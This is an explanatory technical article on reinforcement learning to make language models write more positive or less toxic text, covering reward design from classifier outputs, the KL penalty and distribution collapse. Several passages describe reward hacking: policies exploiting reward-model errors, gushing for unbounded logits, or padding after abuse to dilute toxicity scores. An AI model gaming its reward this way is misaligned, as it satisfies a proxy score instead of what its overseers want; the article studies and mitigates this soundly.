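# Tuning language models for lower toxicity or positive sentiment with reinforcement learning

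## What is trained, and what the reward is

Reinforcement learning can tune a language model to write text that scores as more positive or less toxic on an automatic measure. A second, usually smaller model scores each piece of text for how positive it is, or how free it is of rude, hateful or abusive language. Training then makes high-scoring text more likely. In the two standard examples, GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) learns to write positive movie reviews, and similar models learn to continue offensive prompts less offensively. If the scoring model has learned from people's choices between texts, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind early chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

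### Prompts, continuations and toxic text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text the model starts from, and the continuation is what it adds. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the model gives "fun" a probability of 0.1 after "This movie was really", and "to" a probability of 0.5 after "This movie was really fun", then the continuation "fun to" has a probability of 0.05.

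That opening is a useful example to follow through the whole process because it can lead to a positive or a negative review. *rlhf gpt2* (2025), a learner's account of building such a training run from scratch, prints five continuations of it by untuned GPT-2. Two continue with "fun to watch", one begins with "great", one begins with "bad", and one describes a film the reviewer never wants to see again. Two also start to read like news stories, with a closing quotation mark and a "said". This mix is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on web pages in general rather than on reviews.

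Pretraining, the first stage of training, trains a model to give high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text, some of which is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over GPT-2's training corpus, about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They estimated that 4.3% of the documents were toxic, meaning that the classifier gave them at least a 50% probability of being toxic. At least 40,000 documents came from links on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined.

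The same researchers then gave GPT-2 about 100,000 sentence openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. With a toxic opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among the 25 was 88%. With a harmless opening it was still 48%. GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger, came out almost the same, at 87% and 50%. (These are worst-of-25 figures. They do not mean that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic.)

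Training data is only part of the explanation. When Gehman and colleagues steered another model, CTRL, to write in the style of Wikipedia, it produced much less toxic text without a prompt, but harmless web prompts still led to a toxic continuation 44% of the time. The prompt also has a strong effect. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. This is unsurprising because the model is built to predict text, and an insult in the first half of a sentence is evidence that the sentence comes from the sort of page where more insults are likely.

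### Why a score cannot serve as a label

In pretraining, the right answer at each position in the text is the token the human writer used. The training program calculates what small change to each of the model's weights would have raised the probability the model gave that token. A sentiment score is a single number for a finished continuation, so it doesn't specify which token should have been at each position.

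The score of a generated text gives no gradient for adjusting the model's weights, because the text is drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A slight change to a weight shifts the probabilities slightly, but the drawn text either stays the same or jumps to something else. This holds even if the scorer is itself a neural network. A program also can't search all possible texts for the best-scoring one and use that as the answer, because with GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than 10^70 possible continuations of 15 tokens. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, met both obstacles when they tried to train on translation scores.

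Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score, not its slope. The model writes a text, the scorer rates it, and the training program treats the tokens the model sampled as correct answers, weighted by the rating. In REINFORCE, which Ranzato and colleagues adopted from Williams's 1992 work, training makes the sampled tokens more likely if the text's reward is above average and less likely if it is below average.

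Training reinforces every token in a well-scored continuation by roughly the same amount, so in "fun to watch" it reinforces "to" as much as "fun". This is a crude way to assign credit, but the errors tend to cancel over many thousands of samples, because "to" appears about as often in hostile reviews as in friendly ones, while "fun" appears more often in friendly ones.

This training works only if the model can already write. A model with random weights would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge from random weights within a reasonable time. They started instead from a model already trained to predict the next word competently, and the GPT-2 runs do the same. Reinforcement learning also gives the model practice at continuing its own text, errors included, as it must when in use. In ordinary next-word training, it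 continues only human text.

### One turn of the loop

Many later projects copy Hugging Face's example *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*. It starts from a GPT-2 that has already had one pass of ordinary training on movie reviews, which stops it from writing like a news story, and loads two copies of that model. One copy is the policy, the model being trained. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here an action is the next token.) The other copy is the reference model, which stays frozen. The reward comes from a third network, the reward model, which is a small classifier trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

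With "This movie was really" as the prompt, one turn goes like this:

1. The policy draws a continuation, for instance "fun to watch".
2. The reward model reads prompt and continuation together and returns a number. For two sentences close to this one, Hugging Face prints the classifier's raw output for the positive class: 2.56 for "this movie was really good!!" and −2.73 for the same sentence with "bad".
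3. The reference model computes how probable the same continuation is under its own, unchanged weights. If the policy has come to favour the text much more strongly than the reference model does, the training program takes something off the reward. This deduction is the KL penalty.
4. An algorithm that limits the size of each step, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), changes the policy's weights so that continuations that did better than expected become more probable and the others less.

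The process then repeats with new prompts. Hugging Face's run handles 256 review openings per step and takes about two hours on a single graphics card. Training changes only the policy, and no one shows it a model answer. It can still follow "This movie was really" with "bad", but with a lower probability. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a published log of the same experiment, records a broad spread of mediocre reviews in the first ten steps and a concentration of positive ones later.

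Training for lower toxicity uses the same loop with different prompts and a different reward. The prompts are sentence openings that tend to lead to abusive continuations, and the reward is a toxicity classifier's score for the non-toxic class.

### The texts behind the prompts

IMDB, one of three collections of text that recur in this work, is a set of 50,000 movie reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Researchers use the openings of the reviews as prompts and the labels to train the classifier. The match is imperfect because each label applies to a full review, while the classifier in Hugging Face's run scores fragments of at most about two dozen tokens.

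In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of English books, and had GPT-2 add 24 more. In the run that used an automatic sentiment score, a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews scored these book passages.

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues used to test GPT-2. They took sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's web corpus and scored each with Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely a comment is to come across as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as the prompt. The prompts average about 12 tokens, and about 22,000 of them are themselves toxic. Because the four quarters are equally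 represented, abusive language is far more common in the set than on the web, and models produce toxic text much more often on these prompts than in everyday use.

### From translation scores to open libraries

The first rewards for text were the scores that researchers already used to grade it. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one, and ROUGE does something similar for summaries. Ranzato and colleagues trained models on both scores, which raised ROUGE on headline writing from 13.0 to 16.2 and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, compared with next-word training alone. The gains depended partly on which score was used as the reward. A headline model trained on BLEU reached only 15.1 on ROUGE.

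In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), a summariser trained only on ROUGE scored highest of the models compared on two variants of the measure, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. Many ended in short, truncated sentences. Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary next-word training fixed this, and raters then preferred the summaries to those of every other model tested.

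In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a different remedy, which is the one still used today. They trained a network on melodies and kept a fixed copy of it, then used reinforcement learning to make a second network follow rules of music theory while penalizing it for diverging from the copy. They fully trusted neither the rewards nor the data, because hand-written rewards are incomplete and a model that learns from data alone produces tunes that wander. The fixed copy was the precursor of today's reference model. They also tried the method on strings of symbols that describe molecules, and it increased the share that were chemically valid.

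Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined these pieces on GPT-2 in 2019. They took the penalty for drift from Jaques and colleagues, used PPO for the updates, and trained the reward model on the choices of paid labellers, who picked the best of four continuations. They first tested the method with the Amazon classifier as a mock labeller, a setup the movie-review example closely resembles. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), treats every task as text completion, in which the model is given some text X and must produce the text Y that should follow, so cheerful fiction, summaries and inoffensive replies differ only in the prompts and the reward.

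Open libraries then let anyone with a graphics card use the method. TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), by von Werra and colleagues, dates from 2020, and its movie-review example takes most of its settings from the OpenAI paper. A second library, trlX, was designed for larger models; *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 conference paper by Havrilla and colleagues as its source. trlX's *Examples* include the same sentiment task, run with PPO and also with simpler training on positive reviews alone.

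### What the small tasks are for now

By 2026 these tasks are no longer frontier problems, and TRL's documentation reflects that. Two of the roughly 45 entries in version 1.12 of Hugging Face's *Examples* use PPO, which is now in the library's "experimental" part, and one of those two is the sentiment task. The largest group, 19 entries, uses a newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), mostly for mathematics, games and tool use.

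The older tasks are still used in teaching. *Hands-on*, a section of a Packt textbook, presents generating positive IMDB reviews as a "toy use-case" for RLHF. In *Homework 2*, from a university course, students write the REINFORCE update and apply it to GPT-2, with Hugging Face's classifier as the reward. The name RLHF fits only loosely when a classifier supplies the reward, because no person judges the model's output during the run. The human contribution comes earlier, in the labels on the reviews.

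Researchers use the tasks to test new algorithms because the reward is artificial, so they know exactly what the model should maximise. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses this to simulate a population with divided preferences. The majority wants only brevity, while the minority wants both brevity and positive sentiment, which the movie-review classifier scores. The experiment can then vary the minority's share. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies the IMDB task to discrete flow models, which do not have to write from left to right. It adds a reward term for the share of distinct words in the text, to discourage repetition.

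Researchers also use the toxicity task to test new methods. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) largely follows TRL's detoxification example to test a new training method, and measures toxicity with a different classifier from the one that supplies the reward. *RL-IF* (October 2026) uses a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model to test a way of tracing which training samples influence the policy, and reports that the method cut toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training. The same prompts are useful for testing methods that involve no training. Gehman and colleagues had set aside a "challenging" subset of about 1,200 openings that drew extremely toxic text from all five of their untuned models. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses this subset to compare ways of steering GPT-2 Large as it writes, and also tests its own method on newer models such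 as Llama 3.1.

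## Building the reward from a classifier's score

For each of its two classes, the movie-review classifier in Hugging Face's example outputs a logit, a raw number with no upper or lower limit. For "this movie was really good!!" the logits are −2.29 (negative) and 2.56 (positive). The training program needs one number, and there are four usual ways to get it from the pair:

- The raw logit is the positive output as it stands, 2.56. Hugging Face's example uses this.
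- The log odds are the positive logit minus the negative one, 4.85.
- The probability p comes from putting the log odds z through the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here p is 0.992.
- The log probability is the natural logarithm of p, −0.008. It is always negative, and it approaches 0 as p approaches 1.

The table adds the matching sentence with "bad", and an invented gushing review with logits of −5 and 5.

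| Text | Raw logit | Log odds | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this movie was really bad!!" | −2.73 | −5.06 | 0.006 | −5.07 |
| "this movie was really good!!" | 2.56 | 4.85 | 0.992 | −0.008 |
| Invented gushing review | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

The last three measures always rank texts in the same order. The raw logit could give a different order because it ignores the other class, but this classifier's two logits are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the raw logit is about half the log odds.

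Published versions of the sentiment task use different classifier outputs as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds from their Amazon classifier. The model card *ppo gpt2 imdb* describes a run that used the same GPT-2 and movie-review classifier as Hugging Face's run, but with the probability as the reward. Log odds and probability rank texts in the same order, but the choice still affects training, which depends on how far apart the rewards are.

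### Flat rewards and unbounded rewards

When a probability is near 0 or 1, it changes little as the log odds change. Raising the log odds by 0.1 raises p by 0.025 when p is 0.5, but by only about 0.0007 when p is already 0.992. Between "really good!!" and the gushing review, the raw logit rises by 2.44 but the probability rises by only 0.008, so using the probability as the reward gives the policy almost no incentive to gush. Near 0, the same effect is harmful. If one continuation has a 0.001 chance of being non-toxic and another has a 0.01 chance, the second is clearly milder, yet its reward is only 0.009 higher.

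Because a logit is unbounded, it still differs between samples at both extremes, but it also sets no maximum reward for positive text. A review that calls the film the greatest ever made scores higher than one that calls it fun, and a review that repeats the claim three times may score higher still.

The effect on the finished model follows from a formula that Ziegler and colleagues give for the best possible policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. That policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to

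(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward / β).

So a difference in reward between two texts multiplies how much the policy favours one over the other. The next table shows this multiplier at β = 1 when the classifier gives the better text a higher probability of being "good".

| Probability of "good", worse text → better text | Reward is probability | Reward is log probability | Reward is log odds |
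|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 1.01 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.99 → 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 |

The bottom row comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, who use it to argue for the log probability. They start from what the tuned model ought to be, namely the reference model restricted to good texts. By Bayes' rule, such a model gives each text its reference probability multiplied by the probability that the text is good. The formula above produces exactly that at β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of p. (This is the version for a classifier trained on labelled examples. A reward model that has learned from choices between pairs of texts has no natural zero, so they first subtract the score of a reference answer.)

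A learned scorer probably can't reliably tell a 0.99 text from a 0.999 text, so a reward that favours the second tenfold mostly amplifies error. A lower β makes this worse. Hugging Face's example starts from β = 0.2, where the best policy for the raw logit would favour the 0.999 text roughly 300-fold, while the best policy for the log probability would favour it by 5%. The actual run stops well short of the optimum for the raw logit, which is probably part of why it works.

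### What happened when people tried them

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* compares three rewards: the probability of the "neutral" class, the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit for "neutral". The example uses the raw logit because training converged most smoothly with it. This is probably because most text isn't toxic, so the probability of "neutral" is close to 1 for nearly every sample and varies much less than the logit. On part of RealToxicityPrompts, the same classifier gave GPT-2's continuations a mean toxicity score of just 0.016.

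This isn't evidence against the log probability, which doesn't seem to have been one of the three. The logarithm of the toxicity score, presumably with its sign reversed, has the opposite shape. It is nearly flat for toxic text and grows without limit as the text gets less toxic.

Smooth convergence is also a weaker reason to use logits than it seems, because some of the variation in logits is noise. In *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, a student prints the outputs of a hate-speech classifier that serves as the reward in a course exercise. The "not hate" logit is 4.62 for "I do not hate you", 4.71 for "I hate you", and 4.31 for a sentence that adds a death threat. All three have a "not hate" probability above 0.999, so a probability reward would be almost the same for each. A logit reward would correctly push the policy away from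 the threat, but would also wrongly push it slightly towards "I hate you" over "I do not hate you".

De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO to continue text in a style that was both negative and informal, using one classifier for each style, and changed only how they converted the classifiers' outputs into a reward. Before training, 34% of continuations had both styles. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

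| Reward | Continuations with both styles | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.5% | 76.6 |
| Raw logit | 52.7% | 98.9 |
| +1 or −1 | 56.8% | 32.3 |
| Dynamic weighting | 60.3% | 31.5 |

Using the probability as the reward barely shifted the model toward the target style. The logit shifted it much further but produced the least fluent text, and when β was badly chosen, the model often ended up repeating itself. The reward of +1 or −1 depends only on whether the classifier gives the style a probability of at least 0.5. Although it ignores how confident the classifier is, it beat the logit on both style and fluency, perhaps because exaggerating the style adds nothing to the reward. Dynamic weighting adjusts the emphasis on each of the two classifiers according to the gradient of its loss. For negative and formal text, the ±1 reward and dynamic weighting performed about equally well,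 with one ahead on formality and the other on negativity.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling. They subtract the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer and apply a sigmoid to the difference. Their test used a chat model, Gemma 2 2B, and a reward model trained on preference data, so it applies to sentiment and toxicity only by analogy. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data and with a correction for length, the model trained on the raw score won 0.1% of comparisons, although its score had kept rising. The model trained on Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid won 47.6%, and the one trained on the plain sigmoid won 70.8%. Much of the benefit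 seems to come from steadier training of the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no such network.

The raw logit is adequate for a short run with a well-chosen KL penalty, as the movie-review example shows. The case for a reward that levels off is stronger for longer runs and weaker penalties.

### Prompt and continuation, or continuation alone

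For sentiment, the natural choice is to score the prompt and continuation together, as Hugging Face and Ziegler et al. both did. The continuation "a disappointment" is praise after the prompt "No one could call this film", but a classifier given only the continuation will score it as negative.

The case for leaving the prompt out is stronger with toxicity. Many of the prompts are already abusive, and the policy can't change them. A slur in the prompt can keep the toxicity score of the whole text near 1 whatever follows, so that a polite continuation and a vicious one earn almost the same reward. The prompt's toxicity wouldn't matter if the classifier simply added it to the continuation's, because adding the same constant to the reward of every continuation of a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

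Hugging Face scored only the generated text when it compared the toxicity of untuned models. A classifier used this way misses abuse that depends on the prompt. For example, "deserve everything they get" is harmless after "People who work this hard" but abusive after the name of an ethnic group.

### Scale, and rules added by hand

Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A β that works with one classifier can therefore be far too weak or too strong with another. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the reward models they trained on human choices. They measured the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores on continuations written by the reference model, and then used

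normalised reward = (raw score − m) / s.

If the raw scores had a mean m of 0.5 and a standard deviation s of 2, a score of 2.56 would become 1.03 and a score of −2.73 would become −1.62. For any reward model, a reward of 1 then means one standard deviation above the untuned reference model's average. Because the reference model never changes, m and s stay fixed while the policy trains.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's original code, describes a second rescaling that OpenAI's paper leaves out. In each small batch, the program divides the rewards by their standard deviation but keeps their mean unchanged. The rewards already include the KL penalty at this point, so the rescaling scales the score and the penalty together.

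Standardising the score by itself with a running mean and standard deviation is riskier. As the policy improves, its samples become more alike, so the deviation shrinks and dividing by it magnifies differences that mean little. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a model trained this way won 0.03% of comparisons, about the same as with the raw score. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of the mean did no better.

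Some requirements are easier to write as a rule than for a reward model to learn. Ziegler and colleagues wanted their labellers to see complete sentences, so they cut each continuation at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens and scored the shortened text. If there was no full stop in that range, they replaced the reward model's score with a fixed reward of −1.

On the normalised scale, the reward of −1 for breaking the rule is one standard deviation below the untuned model's average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in six of the untuned model's continuations would score below −1, and those would get a higher reward if they broke the rule. This probably matters little in practice, because the policy can get a still higher reward by writing a cheerful sentence that ends on time. Subtracting a penalty from the score instead avoids the problem. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* has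 a setting that does this for texts that lack the end-of-text token, and its sample command sets the penalty to 1.0.

### One score per text or one per sentence

All the rewards so far assign one score to the whole finished text, so they can't identify which sentence contains an insult. The training program adds the score at the last token, and every other token gets only its share of the KL penalty.

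Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, score the text again after each sentence. Write T for the toxicity score from Perspective API, which runs from 0 to 1. The reward for the j-th sentence is

T(sentences 1 to j − 1) − T(sentences 1 to j),

which is the fall in toxicity that the new sentence causes. Suppose a continuation has three sentences, with an insult in the second, and count the toxicity of an empty text as 0.

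| Sentence | Toxicity of the text so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2. Insult | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| 3. Harmless | 0.45 | +0.15 |

Most of the penalty comes at the end of the second sentence, which contains the insult. The three rewards add up to −0.45, the negative of the final toxicity score. The whole-text reward in the same paper is 1 − T, here 0.55, so the two totals differ by exactly 1 for any text. Unless the algorithm discounts later rewards, both versions therefore favour the same texts, and the sentence-level version only makes it easier to learn which sentences to avoid. As with the whole-text reward, a policy could recover some of its loss by following abuse with padding, since the third sentence earns a positive reward for diluting the insult.

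Wu and colleagues compared the two rewards on RealToxicityPrompts, with GPT-2 Large as the policy and continuations of up to 48 tokens. Each training run used 200,000 continuations and took about 22 hours on two A100 GPUs. To measure toxicity, they sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the highest score, and averaged it over prompts and three training runs. They also tested GeDi and DExperts, which use additional language models to steer the choice of each token during generation.

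| Model | Toxicity (highest of 4) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untuned | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The whole-text reward cut toxicity by about a third and the sentence-level reward cut it by more than half, with almost no loss of fluency. The variety of word sequences stayed about the same with both rewards. Toxicity fell much faster during training with the sentence-level reward.

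Wu and colleagues searched the same grid of settings for each reward and picked settings that gave similar perplexity, so the two runs used different KL penalties, with β = 0.3 for the whole-text reward and β = 0.1 for the sentence-level reward. In their search, a higher β meant lower perplexity and higher toxicity, so part of the gap in toxicity comes from the weaker penalty. This still favours the sentence-level reward, which reached similar perplexity with a β one third as large.

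A more serious limitation is that Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test score. The experiment shows that the policy learned to get better scores from Perspective, but not how much of the improvement a human reader would notice. The method also needs more calls to the service, one for every sentence of each continuation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) applies the same idea to single tokens. The reward for a token is the change it causes in the classifier's probability for the wanted class, put through a sigmoid. The paper again justifies this with Bayes' rule. To write text of a given class, a model should multiply each token's ordinary probability by the ratio of the class probability after the token to the class probability before it. A token added to text that is already clearly positive should therefore get little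 credit, even if the final score is high.

Because of the sigmoid, a token that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5, and even the worst possible token earns 0.27, so the rewards no longer add up to the change in the final score. On its own, such a reward would favour longer texts wherever the policy can choose the length. Scoring every token also requires a classifier that can handle unfinished sentences. For example, "This movie was really not" looks like the start of a complaint, but the next word could be "bad".

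### More than one classifier

Rewarding reviews for being both positive and non-toxic requires combining two scores. Adding the logits, the obvious method, lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on the other. Wang and colleagues give an example that applies directly here. Suppose text A has a 0.9 probability of being positive and the same probability of being non-toxic, while text B's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.45. The log odds add up to 4.39 for each text, so both get the same reward, even though B is more likely toxic than not.

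Adding log probabilities avoids this, because it is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The products are 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so at β = 1 the best policy favours A by a factor of 1.8. The product is the probability that the text has both qualities, if the two judgements are independent given the text. When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. Models trained on the raw sum usually got worse on one of the two qualities.

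Adding rewards together also requires choosing their weights, and modest changes to the weights can alter the text substantially. Wu and colleagues' second experiment, on answering questions from Wikipedia passages, combined separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Doubling the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 to 75 tokens, and the share of sentences that the accuracy model classified as error-free fell from 86% to 76%.

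## Keeping the tuned model close to the original

However carefully someone builds the reward, a policy can still find odd text that happens to score well. The main safeguard is the KL penalty, which makes it costly for the policy to drift from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the penalised reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy assigns the continuation probability π(y|x), and the frozen reference model assigns it ρ(y|x). The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the logarithm is natural.

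Suppose the reference model gives "fun to watch" a probability of 0.005 after "This movie was really", and training has raised this to 0.02. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39, so at β = 0.2 the deduction from the reward is 0.28, which is small compared with a raw logit of about 2.5. If training had made some other text a million times more likely, the deduction would be 2.76, more than the entire reward.

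When the policy has made a text less likely than it was under the original model, the log ratio is negative and the penalty raises the reward. On average the penalty still lowers the reward, because the policy generates texts it has made more likely more often than texts it has made less likely. The average log ratio over the policy's own output is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every text.

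Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and for the style tasks it is part of the task definition. In those tasks, they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty plays the same role when the reward comes from a sentiment classifier, which scores only sentiment.

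### Why the reward alone leads to collapse

Without the penalty, training maximises the average reward, which is the sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over all continuations y. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, and it equals that value only if all the weight is on it. So for each prompt, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring continuation.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it can happen even when the reward is accurate. Suppose a classifier matched human judgement exactly and rated "a joy to watch" above every other ending for "This movie was really". The policy with the highest expected reward would complete that prompt with "a joy to watch" every time. Even people who agree that this ending is the best wouldn't want a model that can't write any other. Trying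 out more varied texts during training doesn't prevent the collapse, since it only makes the top-scoring text easier to find.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where a user might want only the best answer. It shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor. For movie reviews and fiction, there is little reason to want only one best answer.

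If several texts tie for the highest reward, the objective doesn't distinguish between them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where acceptable text gets a reward of 1 and all other text gets 0. A policy that always repeats one acceptable sentence then gets the same reward as one that writes many different acceptable sentences, and nothing in plain REINFORCE favours the more varied policy.

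In practice, training usually stops before the collapse is complete. Korbak and colleagues list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

### The best policy under a penalty

In full, the earlier formula for the best policy is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation takes three steps, and Dymetman gives a compact version of it.

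1. The average penalised reward is J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))].
2. Because r equals β log e^(r/β), the expression in square brackets equals −β log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))].
3. By definition, ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) is Z(x) π*(y|x). Putting this into step 2 and averaging gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence, so its minimum is zero, reached when π equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means bringing the policy as close as possible to π*.

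A toy case with only three possible continuations shows what β does. At β = 1, the reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are multiplied by e^(−1), e^(0.5) and e^(2.5), which gives 0.22, 0.49 and 1.22. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.93, gives the tuned probabilities.

| Continuation | Reward | Reference model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
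| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | under 0.001 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| Average reward | | −0.20 | 0.09 | 1.59 | 2.50 |
| KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, a policy that always wrote C would have an average reward of 2.5 and a KL of 2.30, leaving 0.20 after the penalty. The best policy has a lower average reward, 1.59, but 0.66 remains after the penalty. Under that policy, the penalty subtracts 1.84 from C's reward and adds 1.66 to A's, so all three continuations have the same penalised reward of 0.66. Training therefore can't improve the policy further by moving probability from one continuation to another.

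At β = 0.2, the best policy has almost no variety left, even though the penalty still applies. The penalty preserves variety only when β is large enough relative to the differences between rewards.

Real text has too many possible continuations to list, so Z can't be calculated and π* can't be sampled directly. PPO can only move the policy towards π*, one batch of samples at a time.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

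Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor e^(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. This reading is exact when the reward is a log-probability and β = 1, as in Wang and colleagues' argument. It is looser when the reward is a raw logit, because e^r is then just a weight that grows with the score.

A network usually can't represent the posterior exactly, so training adjusts it to minimize KL(π‖π*), its divergence from the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. They also use sampling methods, the simplest of which, applied to language models, is to generate text with the reference model and discard whatever is unacceptable.

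This view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. If a tuned model gushes, the target π* may itself give gushing text high probability, in which case more training makes things worse. The target may also be sensible but poorly approximated by the trained model.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about tuning language models. They say that reinforcement learning produces degenerate text without a KL term, and that minimising a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL term works because it matches a distribution, although it can also be described as maximising reward.

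Their example of the second half is generative distributional control (GDC), a method by Khalifa and colleagues. The user first specifies a target distribution, for instance the reference model with every text that contains a curse word removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Training then minimises the "forward" divergence KL(π*‖π), instead of the "reverse" divergence KL(π‖π*) that the usual penalty implies. The forward divergence averages over texts drawn from the target, so it penalises the policy for giving low probability to any text that is likely under the target. The reverse divergence mainly penalises the policy for producing texts that are unlikely under the target. Because the forward divergence doesn't average over the policy's own samples, minimising it is not equivalent to maximising an expected reward. According to Korbak and colleagues, GDC gets results comparable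 to those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, it needs samples from the target, or a good approximation to them.

Treating the problem as inference is a useful way to think about it, but doesn't by itself protect variety. At β = 0.2 in the toy case, the posterior is well defined but still puts nearly all the probability on one text. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), makes a milder argument. It treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching and borrows a technique from reinforcement learning to make distribution matching less noisy.

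The 2022 paper also lists several of its own limits. It takes the reward as given, although any reward model is an imperfect proxy whose mistakes a policy can exploit. It doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. It also gives little guidance on practical settings, most obviously β.

### Setting β

The simplest choice is a fixed value. In their summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Such numbers are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the reference model. Dymetman works this out for rewards of 1 and 0. If the reference model already succeeds with probability A, the β whose best policy succeeds with probability μ is

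β = 1 / [log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − A) / A)].

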